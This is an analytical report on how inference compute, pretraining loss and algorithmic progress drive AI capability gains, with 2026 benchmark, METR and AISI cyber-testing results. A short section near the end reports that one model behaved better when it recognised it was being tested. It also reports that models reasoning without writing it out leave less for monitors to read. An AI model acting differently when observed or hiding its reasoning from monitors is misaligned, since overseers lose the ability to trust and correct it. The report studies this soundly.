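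OpenAI measured how much good selection helped a model at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A version of o1 with extra training in programming generated many candidate programs for each problem and could submit 50 of them. It scored 213 points when a selection system chose the submissions, but would have averaged 156 with random choices. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, with no selection system other than the contest's own grader, which identified the successful programs.

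The danger also depends on how easily a user can recognize a correct answer. Someone who wants a program to work can often test it within seconds, so they can fail many times and keep trying. In biology a test may take weeks of laboratory work, and a novice has little means of telling a sound suggestion from a plausible wrong one.

The formula can also overestimate the number of successes. If a model averages 1% because it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, a hundred attempts at each problem will still solve only 1% of them. The formula can underestimate successes when someone applies it to successive stretches of one long chain. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) points out that the formula treats every stretch as a fresh start, although an unfinished chain may already contain a workable strategy that only needs more time.

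### The results of 2024

The 2024 AIME is an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on it rose smoothly with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking time. With a single answer per problem, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without o1's training. A majority vote among 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring system raised it to 93%. The larger number of answers may not explain all of the increase from 83% to 93%, because the method of choosing also changed.

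The o3 test used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule, and must produce the exact output for a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two levels of compute, on 100 tasks that the organisation had kept out of public view:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
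| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens, all tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Both columns average about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the roughly 172-fold increase in compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. It roughly halved the failure rate, at a cost of about $38,000 for each additional task solved. Another increase of the same size would have raised the cost to nearly $800,000 per task, solved or not. ARC Prize later described the test as applying close to the maximum resources to the benchmark.

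The gain from one model to the next was much larger. OpenAI's GPT models rose from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Even at its lower setting, o3 scored about 70 points higher than GPT-4o. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase". For language models it fits the definition of a threshold jump, although simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier. The jump came from a new kind of training that made long reasoning useful. ARC Prize stressed that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the same result.

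Part of the leap may come from preparation for the test, because OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of ARC's public training tasks. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model from the one tested. Neither caveat changes the conclusion about compute, since both columns describe the same system. The puzzles are very different from any task that could hurt people.

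### Where the benchmarks stand now

Leading models now score at or near the maximum on these tests. In November 2026 ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, level with models from Google and Anthropic. Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version on which ARC Prize had expected o3 to score under 30%. It also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. Scores are also high in competition mathematics. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 60 competition problems, and it solved 95% of them with one answer each, at about ten cents a problem.

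The cost of a good score fell faster than the scores rose. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, compared o3 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 a year later. The cost per task had fallen by a factor of 390, from about $4,500 to $12. They attribute this largely to a reduction in parallel computation, as the newer model needed far fewer than a thousand attempts.

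Large gains on ARC-AGI-3 have also come from changing what a model carries forward as it works, which has little to do with the amount of thinking. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. In the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, it scored 62.7% at a total cost of $26,000. In a harness that preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. In late July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had described a similar effect in GPT-5.6.

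With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium reasoning effort, so maximum effort scored higher. It also cost less, because more thought before each move led to fewer moves. A capability curve therefore describes a model together with its harness. A better harness can quickly shift the whole curve, and tests that use a poor one will understate what the model can do.

### Ord's exchange rates

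In October 2025 Ord used OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate how much of one kind of compute a developer would need to replace another. A hundredfold increase in thinking time had raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, which he considered typical of reasoning models. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning had raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same improvement. Developers would therefore need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much thinking.

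He then drew on earlier estimates that using about 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance as much as using 100 times more training compute. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. To get one such improvement from reinforcement learning alone, a developer would need 1,000², or a million, times as much reinforcement learning compute.

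The same idea fits a formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

accuracy ≈ f(α log C_train + β log C_test)

C_train and C_test are training and inference compute, and f is an increasing function. Under Ord's first exchange rate, two tenfold increases in training compute have the same effect as three in inference compute, so α is 1.5 times β. His figures would give reinforcement learning a coefficient of half β.

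Reinforcement learning seemed cheap at first because it was a tiny share of the training budget. Ord estimated that developers had increased it about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Another million-fold increase would, by his calculation, take five years of the world's electricity production. He therefore expected compute to bring less progress, and more of that progress to come from longer, more expensive thinking.

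The evidence for these rates was thin. The charts came mostly from one company and one exam, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. The rates also depend on how a model uses its time. If o3 had followed Ord's typical curve, and that curve had the usual S shape, 172 times more compute would have raised its ARC score from 75.7% to about 99%. It reached only 87.5%, probably because the extra compute was used only for separate attempts.

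Other comparisons put the value of inference higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a rule of thumb that a model with 7 billion parameters can match one with 70 billion on reasoning tasks if it writes 64 times as many tokens. If the larger model also trained on ten times as much text, it used 100 times the training compute, and at Ord's rate the smaller model would need 1,000 times more inference to match it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared a small model given extra thinking time with one about 14 times larger. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the small model could match the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time. Extra sampling cannot make up for missing training on a problem with p = 0.

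Progress since October 2025 has not slowed the way Ord expected. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 13% in early 2026 to 100% by November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year in the ARC Prize contest, which limits the hardware each entry may use. Because of that limit, extra inference cannot explain most of the rise, and no developer could have increased reinforcement learning a millionfold.

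This does not show that the exchange rates were wrong, because they apply when the training method stays the same. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post that repeats figures from Epoch AI, gives an example that could be consistent with Ord's rates. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. At Ord's rates, cutting thinking by a factor of 8.6 would take about 74 times more reinforcement learning or about 4 times more pretraining. A company could plausibly have done that much more pretraining, though better data or algorithms may explain the saving instead. Because developers have kept finding new ideas, Ord's figures are best read as estimates of the compute that progress would take without them.

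### What a few more attempts buy in 2026

Yang and colleagues tested how much current models gain from a modest increase in thinking. They gave five of the cheaper reasoning models 350 tasks: the 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in everyday apps, and 30 jobs at a computer's command line. Each model first answered once. With up to twice the budget, it made two attempts and kept one. With up to four times the budget, it either made three attempts and judged them itself or criticised and revised its first answer. On workflows and command-line jobs, the models instead compared plans and carried out only one, or reviewed their progress every two steps, because an agent cannot always undo its actions.

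The average changes, in percentage points, were as follows. Only two of the models took part in the revision tests, and only three in the parallel tests at the command line:

| Type of task | Two attempts | Three attempts and a judge | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

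The programming results look contradictory because they combine two steps, finding a correct program and choosing it for submission. The final success rate is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, multiplied by the chance of submitting a correct one when it exists. One model, GLM-5, produced at least one correct program for 88 of the 100 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55. In most of the lost cases, the judging stage returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in such cases, the average loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6.

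Choosing the program that passed the most public examples worked even better. Across all five models, at least one attempt was right in 457 of 500 cases. The judge submitted a correct program in 376 cases, while choosing by public examples did so in 453. Mathematics had no such examples to run, and the problem there was poor judgement. Qwen3-Next found a right answer to 38 problems but submitted a right answer to only 30.

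Revision can also lower accuracy because a model may change right answers to wrong ones. If a model starts with accuracy p, corrects a fraction r of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of its right ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − p)r − pd. A model that corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones gains accuracy only if it started below 80%, because above that level it spoils more answers than it corrects.

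The workflow results would be the most relevant to dangerous tasks, which usually take many steps and involve irreversible actions, but they are also the hardest to interpret. MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage of the procedure in 159 of 160 workflows, often before it had carried out any plan, so its score is almost no evidence of whether comparing plans helps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better, but comparing two plans raised its total only from 78 workflows to 82, and regular self-review lowered it to 55.

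Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, completed 148. It also beat every cheaper model on mathematics and command-line tasks, whatever extra budget they had. DeepSeek's best mathematics result cost about 18 cents a problem at peak prices and 9 cents off-peak, compared with 10 cents for Opus. In these tests, better training improved results more than a fourfold budget did. However, the study used simple methods and small budget increases, and it gave the strongest model no extra thinking time, so its results don't show what happens when a leading system thinks a thousand times longer.

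### Slow gains at one model, fast gains across models

On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If a score rises from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase, each doubling adds about 9 points but requires as much additional compute as was already in use. A developer who measures the model at 1, 10 and 100 units can make a reasonable forecast for 1,000. Nobody reaches 10,000 units by accident, because the bill grows with the compute. If Sable had followed such a curve, Galvanic would have had several chances to anticipate its capabilities from cheaper runs.

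The argument is weaker for a single task than for a benchmark. Under the pass@k formula, raising the chance of success from 20% to 80% on a task with a small p takes only about seven times as many attempts. Benchmark curves are flatter because they average over tasks that cross this range at different points. One dangerous task could therefore become feasible over a much narrower range of compute than the average score suggests. Testers can still anticipate this if they can estimate p, which is difficult when p is very small.

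Better training changes p itself, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how extra thinking helps a moderately capable model a great deal, but does little for one that is too weak or one that already solves most problems. Suppose a new model raises p on some task from 0.01% to 1%. A test with one attempt would barely show the difference, because both models nearly always fail. With 100 attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, the old model solves the task 1% of the time and the new one 63%, so the success rate jumps between models even though each model's own rate rises gradually with more attempts.

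Falling prices then let more people afford the same performance. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions. At that rate, a task that costs $4,560 would cost $26 after about 17 months. Cheaper tokens account for only a small part of such declines. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Most of the rest comes from smaller or better models reaching the old score.

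The cost of solving harder problems may fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but by a factor of only 3.2 a year on the harder 2024 AIME. At the slower rate, a fall from $4,560 to $26 would take more than four years. Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. New abilities tend to be expensive when they first appear, even as older ones become cheap.

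Cheap systems can also run outside any company's control. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours on four modest GPUs without internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many small improvements in design, inference and training rather than a single breakthrough.

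Because of this order of events, a developer that pays for thousands of attempts at a dangerous task during safety testing can see some of the capabilities that ordinary users will be able to afford a year or two later, and can prepare safeguards in the meantime. Developers don't get this warning from tests at everyday budgets, and even with expensive tests they can't see what the next round of training will add.

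## GPT-4.5 and the pretraining loss curves published in 2026

Extra thinking time raises a finished model's success rate by degrees, so a new training run is the likelier source of a jump. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a good place to start. OpenAI made it with a larger pretraining run than its predecessors and did not train it to write out long chains of reasoning. It predicted text better than GPT-4o, yet it scored lower on general ability than o1 and o3, whose base models were weaker. (A base model is a model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.)

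The figures behind this comparison became public only in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's base models and proposed loss as one basis for common limits on AI development. Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

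### A lower loss and a lower score

Kaplan set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation that created the index, Anthropic added many of its own benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The public scores can still show whether an outside index ranks the models in the same order. The losses and AECI scores in the table come from two accounts of Kaplan's post: Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores with their uncertainty ranges.

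| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

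The two companies measure loss on different text, so an OpenAI loss cannot be compared with an Anthropic one. At OpenAI, the AECI rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 while the loss stayed the same. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, so the larger run improved ability, but less than reasoning training did. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3. For scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. The public ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap, so their order is fairly secure, but the small gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is within the margin of error.

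The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because o3 had both extra training and extra thinking time, and the table contains no model that combines GPT-4.5's base with o3's reinforcement learning. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound, since reinforcement learning can raise ability further.

GPT-4.5's developers had reason to expect a lot from a small fall in loss. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says the team thought of pretraining as compression, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the number of bits needed per token. For OpenAI's test text, that number fell from 1.30 with GPT-4o to 1.26 with GPT-4.5, a saving of 3%. The article argues that such small savings can lead to disproportionately large changes in a model's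 behavior.

The 10-point gain is consistent with that argument, but GPT-4.5 did not advance the frontier, because o1 had already reached 142 two months earlier. It is also unclear whether GPT-4.5 was ahead of the trend for models without reasoning training, because Epoch AI's range for the original GPT-4 (114.6 to 132.7) is too wide to establish how fast such models had been improving.

### OpenAI's losses since 2022

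Pachocki's data covered 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured their loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

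Perplexity is another way to express the same measurement:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. METR's two lines show perplexity falling by about 2% and 14% a year. GPT-4o's perplexity was 2.47 and GPT-4.5's was 2.40. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761, or a perplexity of 2.14. The unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, or a perplexity of 2.08.

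These percentages may understate the improvement. Code contains arbitrary choices, such as variable names, that no model can predict, so the loss can never reach zero. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, GPT-4.5 would have removed 9% of GPT-4o's avoidable loss, and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%. If it were 0.7, the figures would be 14% and 70%. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself names this unknown minimum as a difficulty with the measure.

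The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Apart from GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after the base model was complete. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a much later model. So for more than a year, OpenAI's best systems improved quickly without using its best kind of base model.

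Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. An artefact could arise if the newer models trained on a larger share of code, because they would then predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that developers are still learning how much code to include in the training data.

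A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also distort the curve. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. If the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, its total loss is 900. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 0.947, so it appears more than two years less advanced. Uncorrected, the change would make the early part of the curve too flat and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It would not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

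Even if the measurements are sound, they don't show whether scale caused the fall. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better data or methods.

METR found that OpenAI's scores on the ECI had not accelerated as much as its improvement in loss, 机器之心 reports. Equal drops in loss evidently do not always bring equal gains in ability. Mowshowitz quotes a related point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is the main difficulty with using loss as a warning. Pachocki still values it, partly because it can show general improvement before anyone has thought to test for a particular ability, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning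 begins.

### Anthropic's losses and its unreleased models

Kaplan's data offer a partial check on OpenAI's, because a quirk of OpenAI's test set would not affect them. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year and roughly twice as fast as before. Pretraining progress seems to have sped up at both companies, though the increase at Anthropic is far smaller than METR's sevenfold figure for OpenAI. The true increase at Anthropic may be even smaller, because the last model in the calculation is internal and appears on the chart before any public release.

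The link between loss and ability is loose in the newer models too:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5 with hardly any change in loss. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

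机器之心 calls the November model a significant leap over Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The gap is 6.9 points. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads METR's recent trend line for Anthropic as a gain of 29 points a year. At that pace, 6.9 points is about three months of progress. Scores rose faster across the three internal models, by 10.5 points between August and November, but three models, possibly of different sizes, are too few to establish a new trend.

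Anthropic already uses the November model internally, and its researchers can observe each intermediate step. Outsiders see only the releases, so they may see the same progress as a few large jumps.

### The same ability from less compute

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Outside estimates had generally been higher. 10²⁶ FLOP is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute and 40 times PaLM's. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, notes that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning.

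Anthropic said that most of its Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that this is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more. If so, Anthropic's best models may still have needed its largest training runs. Anthropic may also be unusual among AI companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data.

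Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in ability in recent years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, as 机器之心 reports. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. But a model's ability is now less closely connected to the size of the run that produced it.

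Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it improves about sixfold a year. If a level of ability takes C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

The compute needed for a given ability halves every 4.6 months, so after two years it is 36 times smaller. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, close to what Google used for PaLM in 2022. A developer who still used 10²⁶ FLOP after two years would get results that today's methods could match only with 3.6 × 10²⁷.

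The sixfold rate is uncertain, and other estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier analysis, put the halving time between about 2 and 22 months and found that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this directly by training small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall only to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ after two years.

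Patel and Han's models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they did not study reinforcement learning. Scale matters here because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with an invented example in which a method increases compute efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Small experiments can therefore understate progress at the frontier, and a rate measured at the frontier may be too high for a small developer trying to reproduce an old result cheaply.

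Scale-dependent methods are also relevant to the argument about Galvanic in the Sable story. If a method helps little in small trials but a great deal in a full run, a developer who extrapolates from the trials will underestimate the result. But Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would give them repeated chances to correct the forecast.

### Why progress sped up

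In a 2026 study, Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three of four measures. On those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so its test could have missed a change. Still, the acceleration may be weaker on tasks that are hard to grade, which include many of the practical steps between a plan and real harm.

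A second acceleration, at Anthropic, has prompted more concern because AI may be causing it. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

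According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The claim that AI explains it is hard to check, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

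The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, which is that Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration, frontier scores would now be rising about four times as fast as they did originally, but each company has sped up only once.

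METR's figures give this account some support. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd similarly judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

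There are two problems with reasoning training as the whole explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if that training was scaled up later. The more serious problem is that reinforcement learning does not change a base model's pretraining loss, and that loss began to fall faster at both companies in 2026. Reasoning models could have contributed indirectly, by producing better training data or helping researchers, but helping researchers is what METR means by AI speeding up research.

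The speedup at OpenAI may have another cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The timing matches the bend in METR's graph. Averaged over both the stall and the recovery, the speedup is much smaller. Loss fell by 0.143 from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times METR's earlier rate instead of seven times.

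A larger model may also account for part of Anthropic's acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's graph using only the largest model family available at each date, first Opus and then Mythos. The results fitted a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the previous rate. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump with no faster trend after it. The redrawn graph comes closest of the evidence here to showing a trend break caused by a bigger training run, but it rests on one change of model family, and Anthropic has not published the compute each model used.

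A combination of these causes fits the evidence better than any one of them. Reasoning training explains the 2024 break well and may explain much of Anthropic's in 2025. OpenAI's recovery explains part of its fall in loss. AI assistance remains a plausible reason for continued acceleration during 2026, although the public evidence cannot confirm METR's figure of 80%. A new training method or a recovery from a stall should produce a one-time change followed by a steady trend. But if better AI systems speed up the research that improves their successors, the trend may keep steepening. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the next year.

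Even the steady version matters for safety testing, because if ability grows twice as fast, tests every six months allow as much change between them as yearly tests used to. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research.

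### Whether larger base models behave worse

A larger pretraining run could also change how a model behaves. Kaplan compared four models that had the same later stages of training, using an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend. Misbehaviour declined as the base models became larger and stronger. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan suggests that a strong base model generalises better from alignment training, while heavy reinforcement learning can amplify mistakes in how developers reward a model.

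He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect better behaviour when observed. The evidence also covers only four models, all from one company, which is not enough to settle the question.

Stronger pretraining may also make misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts this concern but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they check.

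## The AI Security Institute's tests of larger token budgets

Pretraining loss and scores on general benchmarks are only indirect evidence of danger. The most direct evidence on how thinking time affects a dangerous ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models for risks. In 2026, AISI tested models on a fixed set of hacking exercises with far more tokens than testers usually allow, and measured how many more exercises the models completed.

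### The same exercises with twenty times the tokens

The exercises are capture-the-flag tasks. Each one is a small, self-contained computer system with a weakness, and a model succeeds if it exploits the weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. AISI's suite has 71 tasks, and AISI estimates that the longest would take a human expert 12 hours.

AISI normally stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. It explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the low cap keeps results comparable between models and leaves enough failures to calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledged that results under the cap understate what models can do.

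AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, measured how much models improve at cyber tasks when given larger token budgets. AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens, while its partner Irregular, a security company, let models take up to 1,000 turns on its private tasks. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaced the older part of each long run with a summary.

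In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the approach to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions. For hacking, they reused results AISI had already collected from ten models, also with five runs per task, so the paper is not an independent check on those results.

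To draw a capability curve, the researchers record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at any budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget, so one set of long runs gives the whole curve. A curve drawn this way can level off but never fall, so it cannot show that extra thinking sometimes hurts, such as when a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

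### Equal gains for each doubling

On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models failed about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. That is about six of the suite's 71 tasks, which a test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded as beyond the models' ability.

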